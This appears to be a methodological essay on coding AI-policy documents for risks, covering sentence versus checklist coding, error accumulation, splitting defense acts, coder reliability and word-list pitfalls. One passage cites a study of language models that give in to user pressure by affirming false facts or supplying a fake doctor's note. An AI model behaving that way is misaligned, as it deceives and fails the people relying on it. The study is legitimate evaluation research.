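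The project's coders did not always follow its rules for units. Benoit and colleagues had to plan for manifestos with no marked divisions, quasi-sentences that ran across several natural sentences, and quasi-sentences with two codes where the rules allowed one.

The conclusion may not carry over from manifestos to laws. A section of a US bill is often a single sentence that runs through a dozen lettered paragraphs. Under the natural-sentence rule, Volkens's passage on international policy contains seven units if the promises are written as bullet points but only two if they are written as running text. An emphasis score for a bill could therefore depend partly on its layout.

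This matters much less for measuring presence, since one coded unit is enough. It also matters less when a unit can receive several codes, as in AGORA and the MIT map. The Alliance's long sentence loses codes only because the Manifesto Project normally allows one code per unit.

### Coding whole documents with a checklist

Coders can also read everything a document contains on a subject and answer a fixed list of questions about it. The MIT map was made in much the same way, except that a model did the coding and used a list of 24 risks instead of questions.

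Ruedin and Morales compared this checklist method with sentence coding. They used both to measure how open or restrictive parties were on immigration, in 283 manifestos from 43 elections in eight West European countries between 1993 and 2013. For the sentence method, coders rated 8,099 natural sentences on a five-point scale from strongly restrictive to strongly open. For the checklist, they recorded whether each manifesto agreed or disagreed with 19 statements, such as "There are too many refugees", and entered zero where it was neutral or didn't mention the issue. The party's position was the average of the 19 answers.

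Sentence coding and the checklist gave very similar results. Sentence coding had a correlation of 0.86 with party positions from surveys of political scientists, and the checklist had one of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The two methods correlated with each other at 0.85. *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* (Ruedin, 2017) reports that trained coders typically needed only 10% to 20% as much time for the checklist as for sentence coding.

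The two methods still measure slightly different things. Ruedin and Morales describe a party that writes at length against irregular immigration and mentions in passing that it welcomes highly skilled migrants. Sentence coding rates this party as restrictive because most of its sentences are. The checklist gives the two subjects equal weight, so they cancel out and the party appears centrist. Emphasis therefore affects the results of sentence coding even when the researcher is trying to measure something else. The share of a manifesto's words devoted to immigration correlated at only 0.42 with the expert surveys, so emphasis alone was a mediocre guide to position.

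This is good evidence for checklists, but it doesn't cover the hardest part of coding AI risks in long laws, which is finding the relevant passages. Before either method began, the researchers had picked out the passages on immigration by hand, with a lot of help from a keyword search. Someone coding a defense act for environmental harm from AI has to find two relevant sentences in a long document, which the checklist coders never had to do with the manifestos.

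A high correlation also doesn't rule out a consistent error in the scores. If the checklist had placed every party one point further towards the restrictive end, the correlation would have stayed the same, but a count of parties above some threshold could have changed a lot. Counts of documents that address a risk depend on this kind of threshold.

Sixteen of the 283 manifestos did not mention immigration, and Ruedin and Morales gave those parties no position, since a party may keep quiet for tactical reasons or because its members disagree. In a study of risk coverage, however, a document's not mentioning a risk is itself a result, so a checklist for AI risks should have separate answers for "not mentioned" and "mentioned without taking a position".

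Ruedin and Morales also warn that coders who judge a whole manifesto may fall back on what they already know about the party. To limit this, they had coders copy out snippets of text as evidence for their answers. The same requirement is useful for a language model, which may have learned about a famous law from news coverage. A reviewer can check a quoted passage in a minute, but would have to read the entire document to check a score that came without one.

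### When any sentence counts

Researchers who code sentences but want to count documents need a rule for combining the codes. The simplest rule is to give a document every code that at least one of its sentences has. AGORA uses a version of this rule. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, staff divide most documents into segments, which often match sections, and a document's record lists every code that applies to at least one segment.

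This rule turns a small error rate into a large one. Suppose a document doesn't address a risk, and the coder wrongly assigns the code to each sentence with probability $f$, the false positive rate. The chance of getting one sentence right is $1 - f$. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ sentences right is $(1 - f)^n$. Any other outcome gives the document a false code, so:

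$$P(\text{false document code}) = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A coder with a specificity of 99% for sentences has a specificity of only about 13% for documents of 200 sentences, because $(0.99)^{200}$ is about 0.13. The chance of a false document code is therefore about 87%.

| Sentences in the document | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
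| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

Long documents will seem to address more risks than short ones even if neither addresses any. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a 200-sentence document that addresses none of the MIT map's 24 risks would receive about four false codes on average. To keep the chance of a false code at 5% for each risk, the coder could falsely assign that risk to only about one sentence in 3,900.

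The rule improves recall. If a coder has a 75% chance of finding each relevant sentence, and its errors are independent, it will find at least one of three 98% of the time. It will still miss a document with only one relevant sentence 25% of the time.

Requiring two coded sentences instead of one doesn't help much. In the example with 200 sentences and a 1% error rate, the chance of a false document code would still be about 60%, and the researcher would miss every ban stated in a single sentence. A better option is to have a second coder check each sentence the first one flagged. If the second coder rejects 95% of the false alarms, the effective error rate falls to 0.05% and the chance of a false document code falls to about 10%. The second coder must not share the first one's mistakes, so running the same model twice with the same instructions may achieve very little. A statistical correction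 can adjust the total count but can't identify which documents were wrongly coded.

Errors within a document are rarely independent. Laws repeat their key phrases, and a model that misclassifies "environmental monitoring" as environmental harm will probably do so every time the phrase appears. If all 200 sentences always received the same code, the chance of a false document code would be 1%. If the sentences came in 20 independent groups of ten, with identical codes within each group, the chance would be $1 - (0.99)^{20}$, or about 18%. When errors tend to occur together, the chance lies between 1%, the figure for complete dependence, and 87%, the figure for independence.

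The average number of false sentence codes is two per document in all these cases, but dependence between errors concentrates them in fewer documents. The wrongly coded documents are then likely to share a subject, such as the use of AI to monitor rivers. A researcher might report that environmental agencies pay unusual attention to harm from AI, when the model has misread one phrase in many of their documents. Because the amount of dependence is hard to guess, researchers should measure the error rate on whole documents as well as on sentences.

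AGORA also mixes units of coding. Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2024 that its codes applied to whole documents, although annotators had begun coding some documents by section. Coding by segment has since become the usual practice, but a minority of documents still have codes only for the whole text. Annotators may notice more when they work through a law piece by piece, so a difference between two documents could partly reflect how they were coded.

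### Too much text or too little

Coding a whole document at once avoids accumulating errors from individual sentences, but the coder may overlook a short provision. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that authorizes US defense spending, is an extreme case because of its length. The GDELT Project, which analyses news and other large text collections, gave the bill for fiscal year 2026 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At first the project had to split the 3,100-page document into eight chunks. After removing line numbers and doing other cleaning, it could give the model all 511,792 words together.

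This shows that a model can process such an act whole, but not that it will detect every relevant provision. A 30-word sentence about data center emissions would make up about 0.006% of the bill. A model that processes the whole text at once may also combine unrelated provisions, such as a finding about one risk and a detailed procedure for another, and give a high score that neither warrants.

Coding one sentence at a time has the opposite problem. In the invented act, the sentence about carbon emissions refers to a "covered facility", which only section 1 defines as a data center for AI. A coder who sees each sentence alone will find none about AI's environmental harm, so the answer drops from one in eight to zero. A coder who follows the references between sections could also count the duty to publish the reports and the fine for late ones, which raises the answer to three in eight.

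Volkens deals with this by telling coders to read the whole paragraph before they code its first sentence. A sentence that only links two arguments, such as one announcing that several measures will follow, gets the same code as the sentences around it. Coders can also use a section's heading to settle a doubtful case, but they don't code the heading itself.

AGORA's annotators consider definitions and cross-references when they decide whether a segment concerns AI, but they assign its thematic codes as if it stood alone. If AGORA had a code for environmental harm, section 2 of the invented act would probably receive it. Section 3 would receive the code for fines but not the one for environmental harm, because it never mentions emissions.

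This limits what researchers can learn by combining codes. A search for segments with both codes would find none in the invented act, even though it fines operators for failing to report emissions. The codes for the whole document include both, but they would also include both if the fine were for something else. Laws often put penalties in a separate section, so this problem is probably common.

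A coder can read more text than it codes. For example, a researcher can give a language model one section of an act, along with the act's definitions and any other sections cited there, and ask for codes for that section only. This costs more per section, but the model no longer has to infer the meaning of defined terms such as "covered facility".

### Splitting the defense acts

AGORA's staff have good reasons for splitting large laws into separate documents. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 has over 300,000 words, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, and most of them have nothing to do with AI. The 2026 act has 37 AI-related sections, which the Observatory lists as separate entries. One requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, while another sets up a program to promote the use of data and AI at diplomatic posts. A single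 record for the whole act would have a long list of codes and give little idea of what any section does.

The division also changes every count of documents. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's set of 147 enacted documents, 111 are parts of five NDAAs, for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The set also includes 19 other laws, so the NDAAs make up 76% of the documents but only 21% of the 24 laws. Adding the 2026 act to the collection would increase the number of documents by a quarter and the number of laws by one.

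It might seem that splitting always inflates the risks that defense acts cover, but the effect can go either way:

| Invented risk | Share of the 147 documents | Share of the 24 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in 30 sections of a single NDAA | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Appears in one section of each of the five NDAAs | 3.4% | 20.8% |

The first risk gets six times as much attention as the second in a count of documents, but the second gets five times as much as the first in a count of laws. The better count depends on the purpose. The number of documents roughly tracks how many separate provisions Congress wrote, while the number of laws roughly tracks how many times it passed something on the subject.

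The Emerging Technology Observatory found that security was the most common risk-related code among the 147 documents, and thinks this is probably because of the many defense provisions. The finding describes the provisions well, but a researcher would have to group them by law and count again before claiming that most AI laws passed by Congress focus on security.

The rule for splitting is also uneven, because a law entirely about AI stays in one piece, however long it is. Thirty-seven sections on AI in a defense act add 37 documents to the archive, but the same sections in a separate law would add one. Whether legislators put AI provisions in a separate law or a broader one can therefore change how much attention a risk seems to receive. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording which law each document comes from and publishing counts of both documents and laws.

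### Weighting the documents

An ordinary count gives a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action, which Hung and colleagues list among the limitations of their study of 684 federal documents. In their data, an executive order that instructs the whole government counts no more than a section of a flood-forecasting act about a research fellowship, which mentions AI as a possible research priority.

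Researchers can give each document a weight, $w_i$, and calculate a weighted share:

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if document $i$ addresses the risk and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, this is the ordinary share of documents. The result can change a lot with other weights, as a collection of three invented documents shows:

| Document | Words | Legally binding | Addresses environmental harm |
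|---|---|---|---|
| Law requiring data centers to report emissions | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| Law on AI in military recruitment | 1,600 | Yes | No |
| Voluntary standard on AI security | 18,000 | No | No |

The unweighted share is one in three, or 33%. Weighting by length gives 400 words out of 20,000, or 2%. If binding documents have a weight of 1 and voluntary ones 0, the share is one in two, or 50%.

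Length is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of importance because long documents are often just detailed or repetitive. It makes most sense as part of a measure of emphasis, and even then the researcher should count only the words about the risk, not the whole document. Giving each law a total weight of one, divided among its parts, fixes the problem with the defense acts, since each of the 37 sections from 2026 would count as one thirty-seventh. But a short law with one sentence on AI would then count as much as an entire NDAA.

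Legal force is closer to what most readers care about, but it is much harder to quantify. Giving voluntary standards a weight of zero ignores the companies that follow them, and a weight of one half has no obvious justification. Agency guidance and orders that bind only the government are similarly hard to weight. Counting binding and voluntary documents separately avoids having to weight one against the other.

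## Writing categories that coders apply the same way

Because the Manifesto Project relies on single coders, its data also don't show how often two people would choose different categories for the same statement. Slava Mikhaylov, Michael Laver and Kenneth Benoit tested this in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*. They had trained coders code sample manifestos provided by the project, which had already published its own "gold standard" coding of them. The researchers compared the coders with each other to estimate the reliability of each coder and category, and with the gold standard to estimate accuracy.

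They recorded the errors in a misclassification matrix. For each category, it shows the share of its statements that coders placed correctly and the share they put in each other category. The team concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" in the project's data and coding process.

They also showed how these errors affect the project's most widely used index, its left-right scale. A party's score is the percentage of its statements in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones. Suppose a manifesto has 100 statements and a coder makes these invented errors:

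| Correct side | Coded left | Coded neither | Coded right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (20 statements) | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither (40 statements) | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Right (40 statements) | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Total coded | 19 | 47 | 34 |

The correct score is 40 − 20 = 20, but the coded score is 34 − 19 = 15. The coder doesn't favour either side, yet the party's score ends up a quarter closer to the centre. A left-wing party's score would shift towards the centre in the same way, so the two parties would look more alike than they are. Mistaking one right-wing category for another would not change the score, but it would make the counts of both categories wrong.

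If an answer key is wrong about a statement, a coder who codes that statement correctly will appear to be wrong. Comparing the coders with each other avoids this problem because it doesn't use the key.

### When merging categories helps

Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit recommended that the project significantly simplify its scheme. Merging two categories removes every disagreement between coders about which of the two applies, but whether this improves the measurement depends on which categories researchers merge.

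In a hypothetical example, two coders sort 100 statements into school spending, teacher pay and farm subsidies. They agree on 20 statements about school spending, 20 about teacher pay and 36 about farm subsidies. For another 20, one coder chooses school spending and the other teacher pay, with each coder choosing school spending ten times. For the last four, one coder chooses farm subsidies and the other chooses one of the two education categories, with the four possible combinations occurring once each.

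| Scheme | Simple agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate categories | 76% | 0.64 |
| School spending merged with teacher pay | 96% | 0.92 |
| School spending merged with farm subsidies | 78% | 0.49 |

The second merger makes no sense, but simple agreement still rises slightly. Merging categories can never lower simple agreement, so a rise is no evidence that the merger was a good idea. Kappa falls because coders with only two categories would agree more often by chance.

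Even a sensible merger loses information, so nobody can use the merged data to study teacher pay. The Manifesto Project has instead increased the number of categories, from 56 in 2002 to 142 in a later version. This does little harm if researchers can add the finer categories back together, but anyone who uses them separately needs evidence that coders can tell them apart.

### Careless coders, unclear rules and ambiguous texts

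Merging categories does nothing about a coder who doesn't read carefully. Disagreements have at least three causes, which call for different remedies. Take the code "environmental harm":

- A careless coder overlooks a sentence that plainly limits data centers' carbon emissions.
- An unclear rule leaves coders to decide for themselves whether a duty to report electricity use counts.
- An ambiguous text has more than one reasonable reading. "Developers shall ensure the sustainable growth of artificial intelligence" could be about the environment or about steady investment.

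A single agreement figure can't tell these apart, but the pattern of disagreements often can:

| Cause | Where the disagreements fall | If the same people code the text again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless coder | On one person's codes, across many categories | That person often changes the code | Training, or a different coder |
| Unclear rule | On one code or pair of codes, in many documents | Each person usually repeats the first answer | A clearer rule |
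| Ambiguous text | On particular passages, among most coders | Several people may change their answers | A way to record the doubt |

Researchers need at least three coders to see these patterns, because when two coders disagree, nobody can tell which of them is unusual. They also need some coders to code the same passages twice, preferably with enough time in between to forget their first answers.

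The causes can occur together. Coders make more careless mistakes when a definition is long, and a vague law exposes gaps in a rule that worked well on clear laws. Looking for the main cause is still worthwhile, because a team could spend a month rewriting a definition when most of the disagreement comes from one tired coder.

Ambiguous texts are the hardest to code, because a stricter rule can make coders agree without making the text clearer. If coders had to treat "sustainable" as environmental whenever its meaning was in doubt, they would all agree, but the count would depend on an arbitrary choice. It would be better to let coders mark passages as doubtful and to report the count as a range. If 38 documents received the code, ten of them only because of doubtful passages, the range would be 28 to 38.

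### Shared assumptions about the source

Agreement figures also miss mistakes that all the coders share. One source of these is what coders already believe about a document's author.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos. They randomly assigned party labels to the statements and left some unlabelled for comparison. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), which adapts the experiment for language models, reports that the statements came from Austrian manifestos from 1986 to 2013. It also reports that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed the original party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language, presumably because such language could reveal which party wrote the text.

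Coders were more likely to code a statement as pro-immigration if it carried the Greens' label, and less likely to code it as anti-immigration if it carried the populist radical right's label. The second effect is surprising, since people expect that party to oppose immigration. Perhaps coders expected harsher language from the radical right, so an ordinary call for limits seemed mild. Labels for centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The results suggest that coders relied on the labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

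The party labels in this experiment were random and therefore uninformative, but a real label can be good evidence of what a party meant by an ambiguous sentence. Using real labels is circular, however, if the purpose is to compare parties. If a coder reads an unclear statement as friendly to immigrants because the Greens wrote it, and then counts it as evidence that the Greens are friendly to immigrants, the result partly reflects the coder's prior belief about the party.

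If all the coders see the real label, they may lean in the same direction, which would raise agreement while making the codes less valid. A researcher who compares AI policy across agencies faces the same problem. The sentence about "sustainable growth" probably sounds more environmental coming from the Environmental Protection Agency than from the Commerce Department.

Researchers cannot always take the precaution of hiding the agency's name in legal texts, because the name may determine who has a duty. They can instead repeat the experiment on a small scale by changing the name in a few dozen ambiguous provisions and checking whether the codes change.

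### What rulings on disputed cases can show

When coders disagree, a project leader often rules on the disputed cases and then reports much higher agreement. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), a study of how AI models respond to pressure, shows how far such a figure can be trusted. Parikh gave 60 language models scripted conversations in which a user insists on a false fact, asks for something improper, such as a fake doctor's note, or wants encouragement for a bad plan. Coders recorded whether the model gave in, and used 17 further codes to describe how it gave in or held firm, for example by warning the user.

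Three people applied the 17 codes to the same 50 transcripts: Parikh, who wrote the codebook, and two student assistants with about 45 minutes of training. Parikh measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of coders:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The three people's alpha was 0.46, so they disagreed 54% as much as they would have by chance. Parikh then compared their codes with those of six language models and ruled on the differences under one set of written rules. Parikh accepted 113 disputed marks and rejected 73, and alpha rose to 0.79.

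The coders did not code the transcripts again. Instead, one person corrected all three sets, which made them more alike. Parikh acknowledges that the 0.79 "largely measures the consistency of one person's rulings". The rulings were also not independent of the language models, since at least three of the six models had proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks.

There is better evidence that some of the rulings were sensible. Parikh corrected the author's own codes before the second person began coding, and that person never saw the models' marks. On the two codes that gained the most marks from the rulings, Parikh's kappa with the second person rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80. The corrections moved Parikh's codes closer to those of a reader who knew nothing about the rulings. But these two codes had the most room to change, so the others may have improved less.

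Earlier in the project, Parikh also used disagreements to find definitions that readers understood in two ways. Parikh had the six language models apply a first version of the codebook and compared their codes with the author's, one code at a time. As a result, Parikh dropped one code, split another in two, tightened the weakest definition and renamed several codes. Parikh rejected a further revision because it made the models agree more with each other without bringing them closer to any of the human coders. Someone who adjusts an AI-risk codebook until several models agree could easily adopt such a revision.

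For now, having several people code the same texts is a more trustworthy way to find unclear codes than asking a language model to read the codebook. Parikh had three models rank the 17 codes by how often two readers would agree on them. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the agreement observed among human coders, and with so few codes this could easily be chance. The coders' own patterns of agreement were also inconsistent, so even a good ranking might have scored poorly.

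A test shows that new rules work only if coders could have applied them wrongly. A project leader can add the rulings to the codebook, then have coders who haven't seen the disputed cases apply it to documents that nobody used to write the rules. If those coders agree, the improvement comes from the codebook.

### Overlaps among the 24 risks

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the categories in their taxonomy are not mutually exclusive. When they used it to sort risks from earlier publications, a single reviewer assigned each risk to the one category that fit best, discussing it with the team where necessary. The MIT AI Governance Map instead rates every document on all 24 subdomains.

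A document that covers several risks can properly receive several codes. Coders may disagree, however, when a single provision fits two definitions, because one may assign both codes while another picks the closer one. The table gives six pairs of definitions that could cause this disagreement, each with an invented provision. The counts are Hung and colleagues' figures for the 684 US federal documents.

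| Pair of subdomains | Documents that mention each | A provision that could fit both |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | 87; 84 | Police must test whether face recognition makes more errors for Black people |
| Loss of privacy; AI system security | 184; 332 | Companies must protect the personal data in their AI systems from hackers |
| Overreliance; loss of human agency | 82; 64 | A doctor must make the final decision when AI recommends a treatment |
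| Power centralization; inequality and job quality | 21; 36 | An agency must study whether a few AI companies receive most of the economic gains |
| False information; disinformation at scale | 91; 130 | Platforms must label news videos made with AI |
| Dangerous capabilities; cyberattacks and weapons | 123; 112 or 160 | Developers must test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon |

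The first four overlaps occur because one risk's definition includes consequences that belong to the other risk. Security weaknesses lead to privacy breaches, overreliance reduces autonomy, concentrated power increases inequality, and unequal accuracy produces unequal outcomes. As a general rule, it would help to code what the provision tries to control, not what might follow from it. The face recognition test would then count only as unequal performance, because it checks accuracy.

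The categories for false information and disinformation differ mainly in intent. False information covers AI systems that spread falsehoods inadvertently, while disinformation covers deliberate campaigns. A law that requires labels on AI videos applies regardless of the maker's intent, so the codebook has to specify whether such a law gets one code, both or neither.

Dangerous capabilities and weapons misuse are harder to separate. The first category covers what an AI system can do, and the second covers what someone does with it. But the definition of dangerous capabilities lists weapons development and cyber-offense, and it includes malicious use as one way these capabilities could cause mass harm. A rule about testing a model therefore fits dangerous capabilities well and weapons misuse at least loosely.

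Researchers could also merge the overlapping codes, but they would need the ratings of individual documents, because the published totals don't show how many documents mention both risks. Anywhere from 87 to 171 federal AI documents (12.7% to 25%) could mention at least one of the two. The low figure assumes that every document that mentions unequal performance also mentions unfair discrimination, and the high figure assumes that no document mentions both.

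The taxonomy groups its subdomains into seven broader domains. Counting by domain would remove the first four overlaps but not the other two, because each of those pairs spans two domains. It would also put environmental harm in the same category as job quality and governance failure, which is too broad for most policy questions.

### Which documents are about fraud?

The table gives two possible counts for cyberattacks and weapons because Hung and colleagues seem to have swapped this risk with fraud in their appendix. The taxonomy's numbering probably explains the mix-up.

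In Slattery and colleagues' paper, cyberattacks and weapons is subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. The project's page on the MIT AI Risk Initiative website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses these numbers. Both sources give each risk the correct definition. Hung and colleagues' appendix numbers the names as the website does, but its definitions closely follow the paper's wording. For example, it spells out "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear" weapons, as the paper does, where the website uses "CBRNE". It looks as though someone matched the website's names to the paper's definitions by number, without noticing that the numbers had changed.

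Both numberings are still in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, lists fraud as 4.3.

This explains how the printed table could have gone wrong, but not what the language model saw when it rated the documents. There are three main possibilities:

| What happened | Documents that mention fraud (good coverage) | Documents that mention cyberattacks and weapons (good coverage) |
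|---|---|---|
| The counts belong to the printed names | 160 (62) | 112 (48) |
| The counts belong to the printed definitions | 112 (48) | 160 (62) |
| The model received each name with the wrong definition | Unknown | Unknown |

Under the first possibility, the mistake was made while laying out the table and would not have affected the ratings, so fraud would be the seventh most mentioned of the 24 risks. Under the second, it would be tenth. Under the third, the model may have followed the name for some documents and the definition for others, and swapping the counts would not correct them.

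Experts surveyed by the MIT team rated finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud, but Hung and colleagues report that only 20% of the documents coded as covering fraud mention finance. If those documents are really about weapons, the low figure is unsurprising and doesn't reveal a gap in fraud policy.

The 20% doesn't help much to show which possibility is correct. Finance appears in 93 of the 684 documents, or 13.6%, so it is somewhat more common in the disputed group. That could be because the group is about fraud, or because documents that mention any given risk tend to be longer and mention more sectors.

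Anyone can check this in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's document view, which shows the ratings of individual documents. A researcher could look up ten bills that are plainly about AI scams and ten about AI weapons. If the scam bills have the fraud code and the weapons bills don't, the counts are probably under the right names. If the pattern is reversed, the counts should be swapped. If both kinds of bill have a mix of the two codes, the documents need to be rated again.

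The mix-up doesn't affect totals for the broader domain, which contains both risks. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map has a similar mismatch between number and name. It lists "3.2 (Environmental Harm)" among the least covered risks, but environmental harm is subdomain 6.6. Subdomain 3.2 is "pollution of information ecosystem", so perhaps someone took "pollution" and "ecosystem" to refer to the environment. Such mistakes are less likely if researchers identify each code by a short name that never changes and keep its definition in the same file.

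### Rewriting the weapons code

The definition of cyberattacks and weapons can match provisions that promote military AI instead of treating it as a danger. It covers using AI to "enhance existing weapons", including lethal autonomous ones, so a provision that funds AI for guiding missiles fits its wording. This problem is particularly serious in American documents. Of the 684 federal documents, 415 mention national security, so coders probably meet such provisions often. The map's rubric requires a document to address the risk itself, but the definition doesn't explain what that means for military programmes.

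A version for coding individual provisions could look like this:

| Part of the code | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Definition | An operative provision that tries to prevent, limit, detect or punish the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks, to make or improve weapons, or to cause mass harm with weapons. |
| Exclusions | Provisions that fund or order military AI without limiting its use. Provisions about what a model is able to do (use "dangerous capabilities"). Provisions that protect AI systems from attackers (use "AI system security"). |
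| Positive example | "A person who uses artificial intelligence to write software that disables a hospital's computers shall pay a fine of up to $500,000." The provision punishes a cyberattack that someone carries out with AI. |
| Negative example | "The Secretary of the Navy shall develop artificial intelligence for guiding missiles." The provision promotes a military use of AI and sets no limit on it. |

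The negative example is more useful than an obviously irrelevant one, such as a provision about school lunches, because it contains many of the words that might lead a coder to assign the code by mistake. It would also need only a small change to receive the code. If it required an officer to approve every launch, it would limit the use of an AI weapon.

Because of the exclusion for dangerous capabilities, a law that makes developers test whether a model can help build a biological weapon no longer counts under weapons misuse, although many readers would expect it to. To count every rule that could make weapons built with AI's help less likely, a researcher would need to combine the two codes and count each document once. The exclusion is still worthwhile because coders no longer have to guess whether a rule about testing should get one code or two.

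Two or three people who didn't write the revised definition should apply it to about 30 provisions they haven't seen before, many of them borderline. If they repeatedly disagree about rules that require human approval, the definition needs another sentence on what counts as a limit. If they disagree only about a provision such as "The Secretary shall ensure the responsible use of military artificial intelligence", the provision itself is probably unclear, and they should mark it as doubtful.

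## When words are matched instead of meanings

Surface-term matching means assigning a code because a passage contains words typical of that code, regardless of what the passage says. For example, a coder might give the weapons code to a provision that funds AI for guiding missiles just because it contains the right words. People and language models sometimes do this by mistake. A word list, also called a dictionary, can only match words, so the errors are easiest to study there.

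### How a word list codes a text

Suppose a researcher wants to find bills that address loss of privacy:

1. The researcher lists words that signal the code, such as "privacy", "private", "confidential" and "surveillance".
2. The researcher adds other forms of these words, such as "confidentiality".
3. A program splits each bill into words and counts those on the list.
4. For a measure of emphasis, the program divides the count by the length of the bill. For a yes-or-no code, it assigns the code to every bill above some threshold, often a single match.

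Now take an invented bill with two provisions:

> (a) The Secretary shall consult the private sector about artificial intelligence.
> (b) A store that uses face recognition may not keep images of its customers for more than 30 days.

The program matches "private" in (a), which has nothing to do with privacy, and this false positive lowers precision. It finds nothing in (b), which protects privacy without using any of the listed words, and this false negative lowers recall. Adding "images" to the list would catch (b), but also every bill about satellite images.

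The bill as a whole still gets the right code because the two errors cancel out. A researcher who checked only the document codes would count the bill as correctly coded, even though it would keep its privacy code if Congress deleted (b).

### A general list applied to company reports

Researchers had been measuring the tone of business texts with a list of negative words from Harvard's General Inquirer project, which was made for another purpose. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested the list on 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008, about 2.5 billion words in total.

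In the annual reports, 73.8% of the matches were words that aren't usually negative in business. Six of them ("tax", "costs", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up 23% of the matches. "Vice" made up another 1.5%, largely because companies have vice-presidents. The list also lacked words that are negative in a company report, such as "felony", "litigation" and "misstatement".

The 73.8% figure comes from judging each word once rather than each time it occurs. "Cost" counts as a wrong match even when a company is describing a disastrous cost overrun, and "loss" counts as a correct match everywhere. The true share of wrong matches could therefore be somewhat higher or lower, but the list still seems unlikely to be a good measure of tone.

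Wrongly matched words do more damage when some industries use them much more than others. Nearly every company mentions taxes, so that word mostly adds noise, but "mine" and "cancer" are concentrated in a few industries. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" alone accounted for over a quarter of the negative matches, and drug companies write about cancer because they make treatments for it. A comparison of tone between industries would then partly measure what business the companies are in. Similarly, matching the word "security" in AI policy could make every document from the Department of Homeland Security look like a rule about protecting AI systems.

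Loughran and McDonald then made a new list of 2,337 negative words by going through the words that appeared in at least 5% of the reports. Companies whose reports contained more of these words tended to have lower stock returns in the days after filing. The Harvard list showed no such pattern, even though scores from the two lists had a correlation of 0.70. A fairly high correlation with a better measure is therefore weak evidence that a word list works. The new list was itself a weak predictor, with a correlation with returns of only −0.021.

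Giving common words less weight helped. The weight of word $i$ in document $j$ was:

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{1 + \log(tf_{i,j})}{1 + \log(a_j)} \times \log\frac{N}{df_i}$$

Here $tf_{i,j}$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $a_j$ is the average count of the words in that document, $N$ is the number of documents and $df_i$ is the number that contain the word. A word that doesn't appear in the document gets a weight of zero, and so does one that appears in every document, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. With these weights, the Harvard list gave results similar to those from the new list. But the formula uses only frequencies, so it doesn't distinguish between a word's meanings, and it can even give more weight to a false match that occurs in only a few documents. Weighting also doesn't correct a yes-or-no code that depends on a single match.

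Word matching can also miss negation. For positive words, Loughran and McDonald checked whether one of six words, such as "no" or "not", appeared in the three words before the match. Legal drafters often put the negation much further away. The check would miss the negation in "Nothing in this Act requires a company to protect its customers' privacy", so the sentence would receive the privacy code.

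### Dictionaries made for politics

Word lists have worked better in political science when researchers built them for the texts they wanted to code. In 2000, Michael Laver and John Garry published a dictionary for measuring the positions of British parties. It has 415 words and word patterns in 19 categories, according to Provalis Research's *Laver & Garry Dictionary*. They included a word only if it was at least twice as common in one party's texts as in the other's. According to *Extracting policy positions from political texts using words as data*, dictionaries of this kind can produce estimates that agree well with hand coding of the same texts and with independent data.

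That success doesn't transfer easily to AI risks, because a dictionary that distinguishes parties well may be poor at identifying subjects. If two parties mention pollution equally often, the word is little help in identifying which party wrote a text, so the rule would exclude it, even though it would still be a useful sign that a passage concerns the environment.

Provalis Research also warns that the dictionary has limited use outside the United Kingdom. *Extracting policy positions* makes the broader point that a dictionary has to fit both the subject and the period of the texts, so a good one takes a lot of work to develop. This work can be easy to overlook because running a word list takes little effort.

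### New texts need new evidence

In a working paper, political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart use the finance example to argue that researchers must validate a dictionary again whenever they apply it to a new problem. They write that researchers rarely do this and instead assume that the scores are correct. The blog post *Be careful with dictionary-based text analysis* reproduces their argument.

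Dictionaries are hard to validate partly because many of them measure fine shades of tone. People can't reliably score whether one text is slightly more negative than another, so there is no good reference to compare the dictionary with. Grimmer and Stewart suggest that researchers either reduce the scale to a yes-or-no category and compare the results with human coding, or check whether the scores behave as long-standing expectations predict. They admit that their own example, a measure of sentiment towards Russia, had not been validated.

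Researchers who code AI risks have less excuse for not checking automated coding against human judgment, because people can answer questions such as "does this provision limit carbon emissions?" More sophisticated methods also need this check, since evidence that a model codes party programmes well is only modest evidence of how well it codes a defense act.

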